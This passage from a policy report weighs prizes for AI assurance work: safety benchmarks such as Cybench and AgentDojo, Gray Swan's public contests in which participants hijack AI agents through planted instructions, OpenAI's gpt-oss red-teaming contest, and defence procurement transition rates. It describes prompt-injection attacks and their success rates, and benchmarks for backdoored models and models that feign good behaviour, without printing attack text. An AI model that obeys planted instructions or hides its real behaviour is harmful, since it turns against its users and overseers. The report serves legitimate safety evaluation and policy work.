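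| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Challenge grant | Part of £465,000 | FAID | Code public | Project repository archived; tool's own repository unknown | Unknown | 2026 |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Challenge grant | £100,000 | Fairground | Alpha package | Unknown | Unknown | June 2026 |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Challenge grant | Part of £465,000 | METHOD | Paper public; code unknown | Unknown | Unknown | December 2025 |
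| UK and US privacy prizes | Inducement prize | Part of $1.6 million | Puffle's system | Code public | Unknown | Unknown | March 2023 |
| UK and US privacy prizes | Inducement prize | Part of $1.6 million | Scarlet Pets' system | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | March 2023 |
| Voice Cloning Challenge | Inducement prize | Part of $35,000 | AI Detect | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | April 2024 |
| Voice Cloning Challenge | Inducement prize | Part of $35,000 | DeFake | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | April 2024 |
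| Voice Cloning Challenge | Inducement prize | Part of $35,000 | OriginStory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | April 2024 |
| Voice Cloning Challenge | Recognition only | None | Pindrop's detector | Commercial product | Unknown | Unknown | April 2024 |
| US competition on detecting and watermarking AI content | Inducement prize, possibly with a contract | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Authority expired December 2025 |
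| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | Government fund | £11 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September 2025 |

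## Prizes for safety benchmarks and red-teaming

A new test for AI models has ready users, which a bias toolkit or a voice detector lacks. AI companies test each new model before release, government institutes test many of the same models, and both can add another test to the set they run. If having ready users matters, prizes should produce usable tests, and data on how models fail, more easily than they produce tools that defend against attacks.

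### SafeBench and its winners

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ran SafeBench, a competition for new AI safety benchmarks, from March 2024 to April 2025 with funding from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The Center offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, and received nearly 100 entries. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists the judging criteria: how clearly a benchmark assesses safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the results are to evaluate. The rules also required entrants to publish their code and data by default, so all eight winning benchmarks were public on the day of the award.

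Cybench, which won $50,000, measures how well a model can hack. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The model works as an agent that types commands and reads the output. Finding the flag solves the task, so nobody has to judge the answer. According to AIMS's *Cybench*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, testers can also split each task into subtasks and give a model credit for the share it solves. Cybench fits one of the criteria awkwardly because models that score higher are better hackers, and its value to safety is as a warning of that ability.

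AgentDojo, another $50,000 winner, tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email, and 629 security cases with planted instructions. The software checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused to open any email would never be hijacked but would be useless. Researchers can plug in their own attacks and defences.

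Outside organizations have used both Cybench and AgentDojo. When it announced the winners, the Center for AI Safety noted that the US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench. In January 2025 the US institute, since renamed CAISI, published results from testing a Claude model with AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in about 11% of cases, while new attacks written for that model succeeded in 81%. In August 2025 xAI reported results for Grok 4 on Cybench, AgentDojo and BioLP-bench, a $20,000 winner, in the model card. By then, at least three of the eight winners had a named outside user.

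| Winner | Prize | What it tests | First public | Does it still separate the strongest models in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether attacks on text models also work on models that accept images | April 2024 | Unknown |
| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for detecting models that only pretend to be well behaved | May 2024 | Not designed to rank them |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Resistance of agents to hijacking | June 2024 | Probably not with its original attacks |
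| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances | July 2024 | Unknown |
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skill | August 2024 | No |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden behaviour in a model | August 2024 | Not designed to rank them |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding mistakes in biology lab protocols | August 2024 | Unknown |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | March 2025 | Unknown |

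### Most winners were public long before the deadline

SafeBench opened on 25 March 2024 and closed to entries on 25 February 2025. Every winning benchmark came out after the opening date, but this is weak evidence that the prize prompted the work, because the rules excluded anything older. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety invited teams that had already written a paper on their benchmark to submit that paper.

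JailBreakV appeared within two weeks of the contest's opening. It contains 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 images, so the team must have built most of it before the contest existed. Poser followed about a month later. Seven of the eight winners were public by the end of August 2024, six months before the deadline, and their makers had ordinary academic reasons to publish. For example, the security company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich presented AgentDojo at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. CVE-Bench is the winner most likely to have been prompted by the prize, since its paper came out after entries closed, but the team may have submitted a draft of something it was writing anyway.

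The prizes were also small for the amount of work. About 100 entries competed for $250,000, an average of $2,500 per entry. Cybench had 27 authors, so its prize came to about $1,850 each. SafeBench was set up as an inducement prize, but for most of the winners it probably worked more like a retroactive one. It may still have drawn attention to the winners, or persuaded some of the losing teams to start their projects.

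### How long a test stays hard

Within a year of winning, Cybench could no longer distinguish between the best models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of the challenges with ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% about six months later. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity results in a later Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ten months after the award, and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100% with a single attempt per task.

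Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about leading models. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 highlights newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A perfect score on Cybench still shows that a model can hack at a professional level, which a cautious company needs to know. But it doesn't show how far the model exceeds that level, and the next model will get the same score.

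The evidence is less direct for AgentDojo. Grok 4's model card put its hijacking rate at about 2% in August 2025, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, though its summary doesn't name the tests. Agents with low measured rates can still be hijacked, as the US institute's jump from 11% to 81% showed. The institute still found AgentDojo's simulated workplace useful, but the attacks that came with it were out of date. A simulated workplace built for a prize may therefore stay useful longer than a set of attacks would.

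Other tests are becoming saturated too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Axios says older tests were built around staged hacking challenges or flaws that developers had already fixed. Cybench uses staged challenges and CVE-Bench uses known flaws, so CVE-Bench may also no longer separate the strongest models.

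### Paying the public to attack AI agents

Red-teaming contests pay people to attack AI systems with permission, and produce a record of failures instead of a finished tool. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, hosts such contests in its Gray Swan Arena. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes, or about 12 cents in prize money per conversation.

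The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor of a month-long contest in March and April 2025, with co-sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, in fields such as finance and healthcare. They made 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded. Prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success, not counting the cost of staff or running the models. The five leading participants tied on 924 successes each, and the organisers had to rank them by speed. Since 924 is 44 settings multiplied by 21 models, these participants had probably succeeded in almost every possible combination of setting and model.

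Gray Swan (2025) gave the sponsoring companies the full set of attacks so they could test their next models. Gray Swan and the institute selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called ART, which they planned to maintain as a private leaderboard and update through later contests (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on ART, so a company other than its makers has used it. Anthropic had helped pay for the contest, which fits the view that a prize works when the sponsor wants the result for itself.

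A later contest dealt only with hijacking AI agents. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, which works out to about $4.60 in prize money per success. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker would, and Gray Swan had asked companies to turn off their extra filters. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often real attacks succeed.

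The number of successes also overstates how many different weaknesses the contest found. The organisers removed exact copies but counted attacks that differed by a few words separately. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 settings. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a finding that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may conceal repeats of the same attack. A few difficult attacks may be more useful than thousands of easy ones. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the selected attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

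### Who gets the attacks, and what they change

Gray Swan gave each company in the hijacking contest the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the UK institute and CAISI all the data. It gave the public the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, about 1% of the successful attacks. None of the 95 worked on any closed model. A bank that wants to check its own agent can write attacks for the public software or ask Gray Swan to run the private benchmark, but it can't inspect that benchmark first.

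Keeping working attacks private is sensible, since a public list would help criminals before companies had fixed anything. Private items also stay out of the training data of new models. But secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on an organiser that works for the companies it tests. In the 2025 contest, seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous in the published results at the companies' request. Anthropic proposed the hijacking contest and advised on its design and on the paper, and its model proved the hardest to hijack. The organisers guarded against bias by hiding the models' names from participants, and two government institutes can check the data, but the choice of settings could still unintentionally favour one company.

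The contests have changed safety tests. Gray Swan uses the attacks in its own benchmarks and was still adding results to the second version of its hijacking benchmark in December 2026. CAISI, the US institute, expects to use the data to improve its own security measurements, according to its paper *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Changes to models are harder to trace to a contest. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. They do not connect this large improvement to the contest, and Google may have achieved it with other data. Companies have a commercial reason to make their agents safer, and they run many attacks of their own, so even a company that used the contest's data might not know how much it helped.

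In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet, again on hijacking AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). New settings appeared each week until 2 November. It is too early to say what the sponsors will do with the attacks. Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards. The private contests may be more useful to the companies, but the public learns even less from them.

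Finding participants is becoming harder. The original Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, and its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to find such attacks automatically, because it considers existing methods too hard to scale. If automated attackers become good enough, companies will have less reason to pay for contests, though people may still find attacks that the automated ones miss.

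Fresh attacks still reveal differences between the strongest models, which Cybench no longer does. In a Gray Swan contest that ended on 27 November 2026, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But the organizers had to pay people for these attacks, and will have to pay them again to test the next generation of models.

### OpenAI's contest on Kaggle

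In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unreported faults in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just released for anyone to download. Entrants could report up to five problems, with enough detail for others to reproduce them, and had to upload their findings as datasets. *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from MCML, a German research centre with a team in the contest, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. The prize money came to about $830 per entry, which isn't comparable with the Arena's $3 per successful attack because each entry was a written investigation.

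Judges chose the winners, and fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop in October. The host was D. Sculley of OpenAI, who had co-written the paper calling AI competitions the gold standard for evaluation. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, one of the presenters, praises the quality of the entries but mentions no resulting change to a model. OpenAI couldn't have fixed copies that people had already downloaded, so any benefit would have to appear in later models or tests.

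Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomes the contest but objects that the sponsor decides which faults count and doesn't have to show what it did about them. OpenAI asked only for new faults, and Weedon points out that it is unclear which known faults the company had addressed. The objection seems right, and OpenAI could answer it with little effort by rerunning the tests in the winning reports on each new model and publishing how many of the faults remain. Outsiders could do the same for later open models if the reports are as reproducible as the rules required.

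### Predicting a test's results without running it

Stanford's AI measurement group, AIMS, ran a contest in autumn 2026 for software that predicts whether an AI system will answer a given question correctly. Such software could save testers money. If an agent test has 1,000 tasks that cost $20 each to run, running only 100 and predicting the rest would cut the cost per model from $20,000 to $2,000.

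AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* explains that entrants submit code that returns a probability for each question. The organisers score it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where 1 means that the system was right and 0 that it was wrong. Lower is better. For a prediction of 80%:

- if the system answers correctly, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
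- if it answers wrongly, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

If the system gets 80% of such questions right, these predictions average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. An entrant who claimed to be certain every time would average 0.20, and one who always answered 50% would get 0.25. Entrants therefore get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1, whereas under log loss, the rule in Facebook's deepfake contest, it has no upper limit.

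The organisers test each entry on up to 1,000 unreleased recorded answers, drawn afresh for each submission. None of the questions are in the training data they supply. This makes it harder for teams to tune an entry to the leaderboard. Instead of cash, leading teams get to present their methods at a workshop and become authors on a paper about the results. The top ten must publish their code under an open licence to appear in the final ranking, but the contest does not guarantee that anyone will maintain it.

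The competition page gives the deadline as 30 November, although AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gave 20 November. AIMS planned to start reviewing the leading entries on 1 December, so there is no final ranking yet. AIMS opened an earlier version in April, with winners due in September, according to its *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open*.

A good score would not show whether safety testers should rely on the software. The software learns from the results of existing models, but testers most want to know what a new model can do that earlier ones couldn't. Software trained on Cybench results from early 2025 would have learned that most of the tasks were too hard for any model, yet a year later models could solve all of those tasks. Using predictions to choose which tasks to run would be safer than using them to replace the test.

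### Why tests find users more easily than defences

Benchmarks need less upkeep than defences, which explains part of the difference. Anthropic could download Cybench and run it without help from Stanford, and the same 40 tasks remained informative for about a year and a half. A defence has to fit into a customer's systems and keep working while attackers change their methods. Running a benchmark still takes some effort, and Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its infrastructure.

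Attackers also have an easier job than defenders, because one successful attack is enough to earn credit, while a defence has to hold against every attempt. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks easily get past defences whose makers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. Their contest included SecAlign, an open model that Meta had trained to resist hijacking, and participants broke it too. A prize-winning defence is no use to a buyer once somebody breaks it, but testers can add the new attack to a benchmark.

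Some contests ask for both attacks and defences, which allows a more direct comparison. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one from spring 2026 that drew 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all built around gpt-oss-20b. It left a dataset of their encounters and a benchmark of 21 settings. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a contest in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants. It is not known whether anyone outside these contests uses the defences. Following up both sides a year later would be a better test of the claim than comparing SafeBench with the AI Cyber Challenge, which differed in tasks, money and entrants.

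The claim that prizes produce usable safety tools holds up better for failure data than for benchmarks. Participants in the Arena wrote their attacks during the contests, for prizes, and companies and institutes received the attacks directly. SafeBench's winners include well-used tests, but the teams had published most of them long before the judges chose the winners, and Cybench's most important users were already using it before it won a prize.

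## How often winners reach operational use, and what the prize added

Contests for AI tools have so far had too few winners to show how often winners go into use. Several US defence programmes have for years run competitions that can end in a purchase, and they publish results for hundreds of entries. Most of the products are not assurance tools, but a small firm with a promising drone faces the same difficulty as one with a promising bias test, because somebody has to buy the product and rely on it after the demonstration.

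### Why one agency can report 14% or 51%

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) finds commercial technology for the US military through challenge-based procurement. A military partner brings it a problem, and companies respond with a few pages or slides. The most promising companies get one to two years to build prototypes. The partner can then buy a successful prototype without holding a new competition.

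*Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, counts 450 prototype agreements from fiscal years 2016 to 2023, of which 62 (14%) led to production awards. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) reports a transition rate of 51%, but it counts projects, which can each include several agreements, and leaves out any project in which no company has completed a prototype.

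The 14% is too pessimistic, because many companies were still building in 2023 and DIU often pays several of them to try different solutions to one problem. The 51% is useful to a military partner that wants to know how often a project with a finished prototype ends in a purchase. A company deciding whether to respond needs to know how often proposals succeed. In the 2024 fiscal year, DIU received 2,436 proposals and awarded 81 prototype contracts, or about 1 for every 30 proposals, according to *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* by its director, Beck (2024). If 14% of those contracts lead to production, roughly 1 in 200 proposals does.

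Beck also reports that 13 more products made the transition that year, which raised the cumulative rate to 56%. The rate as a share of all agreements stayed at 14% (75 of 531).

DIU counts a transition when a completed prototype leads to a production or service contract with a government body, which can miss tools that people use. In a project on disruptions to satellite navigation, three of the four prototypes were supplying data to military operations by November 2024, but GAO mentions no production contract for them. The count also depends on when it is taken. Two companies finished prototypes of an underwater drone in 2019, and the Navy gave one of them a production contract only in 2023.

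DIU officials told GAO that a rate of about 50% reflected a reasonable level of risk. That seems sensible, since an office that never failed would probably be avoiding difficult problems. But GAO found that DIU could not tell whether it had achieved enough transitions, because it had not set targets consistently. In 2023, DIU concluded that its work had a limited effect, partly because the military struggles to buy new technology in large quantities. GAO recommended that DIU set measurable goals, and DIU replied in May 2025 that a working group would do so, according to GAO's record of the recommendation.

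DIU's results partly support the view that a prize needs a buyer. Its military partners provided over 90% of the money for the prototypes, so they had a stake in the result before any were built. In one project, US Cyber Command was ready from the start to pay for both the prototypes and the purchase, and three of the four prototypes led to production awards. However, DIU takes on a problem only after confirming that a commercial market exists to address it. Its rate therefore measures how often the military buys things that companies can nearly make already, and the rate for new inventions should be lower.

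The Army Applications Laboratory's *AAL Performance Report* (2025) gives a transition rate of 52% of completed projects, or 23 technologies, which is close to DIU's rate. The figure includes technologies that have gone to soldiers as well as those that have joined an established Army programme, so some might not qualify under DIU's definition.

### The Army's contests for AI risk tools

The Army's xTech programme is closer to an ordinary prize. It pays cash to the winners of each round and gives many of them a chance at a follow-on contract. By February 2025 it had received 6,367 submissions to 39 competitions, paid $25 million in prizes and counted $206 million in follow-on contracts, according to a presentation by its manager, Stillman (2025). Stillman does not report how many winners received those contracts, so the transition rate cannot be calculated from these figures, and a few large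 contracts could account for most of the money.

According to the same presentation, companies that went through xTech's training scheme won $1.1 billion in contracts, over five times as much. That figure apparently includes any government contract the companies won during or after the training, so some of the money may have nothing to do with their contest entries.

One xTech contest, xTechScalable AI 2, dealt directly with AI assurance. The Army launched it in March 2024, with one topic on tools for automated AI risk management and another on testing AI systems. *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024) lists the 16 finalists, including Credo AI, which makes software for managing AI risks and rules, and Striveworks, which makes software for comparing models. Trail of Bits, the runner-up in the AI Cyber Challenge, entered a tool that examines an AI system's components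 for weaknesses.

More than 200 companies applied. Twelve winners received awards in October 2024 and could then propose research contracts worth up to $2 million each (Comanse, 2024, *xTech Scalable AI 2 Competition*). The $100,000 first prize went to Protopia AI, whose product protects the data an AI system processes.

At least two finalists later received contracts. Dynamo AI (2025), which entered as DynamoFL, announced in December 2025 that it would build tests and safeguards for the Army under a contract on the contest's risk management topic. In January 2026, Striveworks announced a contract to test and evaluate AI models and credited its performance in the contest, according to IC News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II*. At least 13% of finalists, or about 1% of applicants, had therefore received follow-on contracts some 15 months after the awards. Other finalists may have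 won contracts without announcing them.

Neither contract proves that the tool has been deployed. Dynamo AI says the Army will have a toolkit ready to deploy at the end of the project. Striveworks' testing service is probably closer to regular use, since the company's broader platform already supports an Army command-and-control programme, but the company still has to integrate the service further into Army systems. Both companies do have a customer that has paid for an assurance tool after a contest, which none of the four British fairness projects is known to have.

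In an earlier contest, on defending AI systems against attack, the Army offered most of the reward as follow-on contracts, worth up to $8 million, and only $370,000 as prizes (Volkwine, 2024, *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline*). The xTech AI Grand Challenge of 2025 offered $2 million in cash for tools that prepare data for AI. Its six winners were also promised mentoring and introductions, but the announcement mentions no follow-on contract (Hepburn, 2025, *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*). Comparing how many winners of each contest the Army is still paying in 2028 would help show whether the type of reward matters, though the tools differ too.

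### When "transition" means another research award

Both contracts came from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), under which US agencies fund research by small firms. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) reports that SBIR and a sister programme have awarded over $77 billion since 1982. Firms compete with proposals and receive money while they work, so this is push funding. Phase I pays for a feasibility study and Phase II for development. In Phase III, the firm sells the result or develops it further with funding from outside SBIR.

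The programme's official transition rate is a poor measure of operational use. According to HSToday, a firm that has won more than 20 Phase I awards in five years must average at least one Phase II award for every four Phase I awards, so it could meet the standard without selling anything. GAO also found inaccurate or incomplete data affecting more than 4,000 records in the database that agencies use to check whether firms meet the standard.

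Phase III would be a better measure, but the Pentagon has no systematic way of tracking it, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). The review instead looked at the Pentagon's other funding for the same firms and found more than $4 of it for every SBIR dollar. This doesn't show that the SBIR money led to the other funding, since a capable firm may win both. The ratio also misses some successes, such as when a large contractor buys the small firm and uses its technology.

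| Programme | Successes | Denominator | Rate | Period | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, by agreement | 62 | 450 prototype agreements | 14% | Fiscal years 2016–2023 | Production award |
| DIU, by project | Not given | Projects with at least one completed prototype | 51% | Fiscal years 2016–2023 | Production award |
| Army Applications Laboratory | 23 technologies | Completed projects | 52% | Up to the 2025 report | Transfer to an Army programme, soldiers or certain others |
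| xTech, all contests | $206 million in contracts | Number of winners not given | None | 2018 to February 2025 | Follow-on contract |
| xTechScalable AI 2 | At least 2 | 16 finalists | At least 13% | October 2024 to January 2026 | Contract for further development |
| SBIR benchmark | Phase II awards | Phase I awards to frequent winners | 25% required | Five years for Phase I awards | Another SBIR award |

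These rates are a poor basis for ranking the programmes. DIU's 51% excludes unfinished projects, while the 13% for xTechScalable AI 2 includes finalists that never qualified for a contract. A programme can also raise its rate by choosing mature products or by counting a small research contract as a success. None of the rates shows how many of the firms would have sold to the military without the programme.

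### Firms that barely won and firms that barely lost

One study, *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), addresses that question by comparing firms that narrowly won an Air Force SBIR award with firms that narrowly missed one. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. A firm just above the funding cutoff is probably about as good as one just below it, so if the winner does better later, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

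The method would fail if evaluators could push a favoured applicant's score above the cutoff, which looks difficult here. For 81% of applicants, at least one part of the score conflicted with the final decision, so a single evaluator seldom controlled the outcome. Firms just above and just below the cutoff also had similar histories. One of the researchers works for the Air Force, but these checks make it unlikely that this affected the result.

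From 2018 the Air Force ran two types of competition side by side. Conventional topics specified a product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while open topics let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The outcome measured was whether each firm had received a defence contract outside SBIR by January 2023.

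| Outcome after winning | Conventional topic | Open topic |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | No clear effect (−8.6 percentage points) | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital investment | No clear effect | +12 points |
| Patent | Possibly fewer | +8.9 points |
| Further SBIR awards | Probably more | No effect |

Winning an open award made a firm considerably more likely to get a later defence contract, since only about 17% of firms in the sample got one. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 21 percentage points. Winning a conventional award seems mostly to have helped firms win more SBIR awards.

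An open award was worth about $50,000, a third of a conventional one. Each award raised a firm's chance of getting a contract by 11.4 percentage points, so the Air Force spent about $440,000 on these first awards for each additional firm that got one. The full cost was higher, because some winners also received Phase II money, which may have helped them win their contracts.

Open topics attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, so differences between the firms, rather than the openness of the topics, might explain the result. Howell and colleagues found that the result held after they controlled for each firm's age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic and later to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, winners of more loosely worded topics produced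 more patents than winners of narrow ones, and there was weaker evidence that they won more contracts.

The study links awards to later contracts only by firm, because summaries of what the contracts covered were not available, so it can't show whether the military used the technology that won the award. A firm could win an award for a sensor and later sell the military a drone. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights, describes the outcome as the military adopting the new technology, but the data show only that the military started buying something from the firm.

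The result is still a reason not to specify the product too narrowly. A hospital would probably learn more by asking for the best way to find patients for whom its diagnostic AI is unreliable than by asking for a dashboard that compares the AI's error rates across ethnic groups on three named measures. Some entrants might find that age or missing records matters more than ethnicity, as King's College London did with its hospital model.

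But openness makes entries harder to compare. Teams in a contest with a hidden test set must all attempt the same task, while the Air Force's evaluators only had to score proposals. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA compromised by fixing the task and leaving the method open, a design the Air Force study doesn't test.

It also can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of searching for a customer. A firm with an open award was supposed to show that its idea was feasible and find an Air Force unit that might want to buy its product. That search may have helped as much as the freedom to choose the idea. Other agencies also can't assume that calling a topic "open" will have the same effect. GAO found that at three agencies, more than a third of the solicitations labelled conventional were as broad as those that other agencies called open.

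### Prizes that increase invention and promises that increase use

The Air Force awards were research contracts. The evidence on inducement prizes is older and mostly about invention. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists prizes for specific technical or intellectual goals, from the longitude prize to the XPrizes, a modern series of large technology contests. It covers 18 prizes, excluding a group of newspaper aviation prizes that had no single outcome. Sponsors had awarded seven by August 2022, and the other 11 were still open.

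That gives a success rate of 39%, but the list can't support a general estimate. The researchers spent only 10 to 12 hours on it and call it incomplete, and they were more likely to find famous prizes than failed ones that had been forgotten. An award also means only that somebody met the goal. The seven successes include prizes for a mathematical proof and for human-powered flight, neither of which was meant to produce a tool that organisations would buy.

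The best statistical evidence on inducement prizes comes from English farming. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the competitions for new technology that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, and compared the prizes on offer with entries and patents. Prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents in the same fields, and medals had more influence than cash.

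Sponsors often choose fields that are already growing, which can make a prize look more effective than it is. For part of the period, the society avoided this by rotating its prize categories on a fixed schedule, and the effect on patents was clearest in those years. Brunt and colleagues also found that the increase in patents was too large to be explained by inventors switching fields.

This is good evidence that a prize can lead to more invention, but much weaker evidence of use, because a patent doesn't show that farmers bought the machine. The shows also put inventors in front of possible customers, which a contest for AI assurance tools often doesn't do.

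There is little comparable research on modern prizes. Sigurdson (2021) found no rigorous quantitative study of how large inducement prizes affect innovation beyond the solution they reward. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) found that scientific topics grew faster after a researcher working on them won a prize, with more publications and more new researchers. That study covered prizes for past achievements and measured activity within science, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone outside science used the results.

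The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines helped expand the supply of a vaccine that already existed. It is therefore evidence that a promise to buy can increase the use of a product, but not that it can lead to the invention of one. A sponsor of assurance tools has to decide whether the tools it wants still need to be invented or already exist but aren't being used. If several good bias tests exist and employers don't run them, another prize for a bias test is unlikely to help much.

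### The same work without a prize

Prizes are easiest to compare with other routes when the task is finding software flaws, because AI companies have built models that do this without competing for a prize. One is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that can find serious flaws. Cybersecurity Dive describes the open-source systems from the AI Cyber Challenge as similarly effective and much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told the publication that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 running Claude over a large codebase and learn very little.

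The finalists have a commercial interest in this comparison. Theori sells its system to businesses. Trail of Bits gives Buttercup away, but its reputation as a security company benefits if customers think its methods are better. Brunson's figure describes what a careless customer might spend, not the cost of a typical search. The finalists' systems also use commercial AI models, so any saving has to come from using those models less or choosing cheaper ones.

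Large savings are possible. When Team Atlanta tried its system on eight open-source projects, AI credits cost no more than $40 per new bug. But that figure excludes the cost of computing and staff time, and the team was testing its own system.

No known independent test has given Mythos and a finalist's system the same projects and budget. The nearest comparison is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Claude Code, which suggests that a general agent can do much of the repair work without a system built for a contest. But Claude Code did not have to find the flaws first, so the experiment does not show how much finding them would cost.

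A fair comparison would give each system the same budget on projects it had never seen, then count the flaws that maintainers confirmed and the hours that people spent checking false reports. If each false report takes an engineer half an hour at $100 an hour, a system that costs $500 to run and produces 100 false reports costs $5,500 in total. One that costs $3,000 to run and produces five costs $3,250.

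A company can also pay for security work directly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with Theorem. Anthropic did not need a contest to find a team for this work. A proof can cover every input within stated limits, while a search for bugs covers only what the searcher tries. But someone still has to update the proofs when the code changes, so maintenance is as much of a problem as it is for a prizewinning tool.

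Such alternatives reduce the credit due to the AI Cyber Challenge but don't eliminate it. Its finalists had working systems in August 2025. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams were already familiar with Mythos's abilities when it arrived. If general models would have matched the finalists by the following year, the contest mainly contributed a head start, public code and a group of people who knew how to use that code.

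### What one deployed tool costs

Sponsors usually publish the prize money, which can be a small part of what a contest costs. In the hypothetical contest with 40 entrants and three winners, outside organisations deployed two of the winning tools, one of which we assume would have appeared without the contest. We also assume that the prizes came to £1 million, running the contest cost £500,000, and each of the 37 losing teams did £60,000 worth of work. To avoid counting the winners' work twice, we assume that their work cost about as much as they won.

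| What the calculation includes | Total cost | Deployed tools | Cost per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money only | £1,000,000 | 2 | £500,000 |
| Organisers' costs as well | £1,500,000 | 2 | £750,000 |
| Losing teams' work as well | £3,720,000 | 2 | £1,860,000 |
| Only the tool that needed the contest | £3,720,000 | 1 | £3,720,000 |

The cost per tool rises more than sevenfold, although nothing about the contest has changed. In general, it is

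(*P* + *O* + *L*) / (*D*(1 − *a*)),

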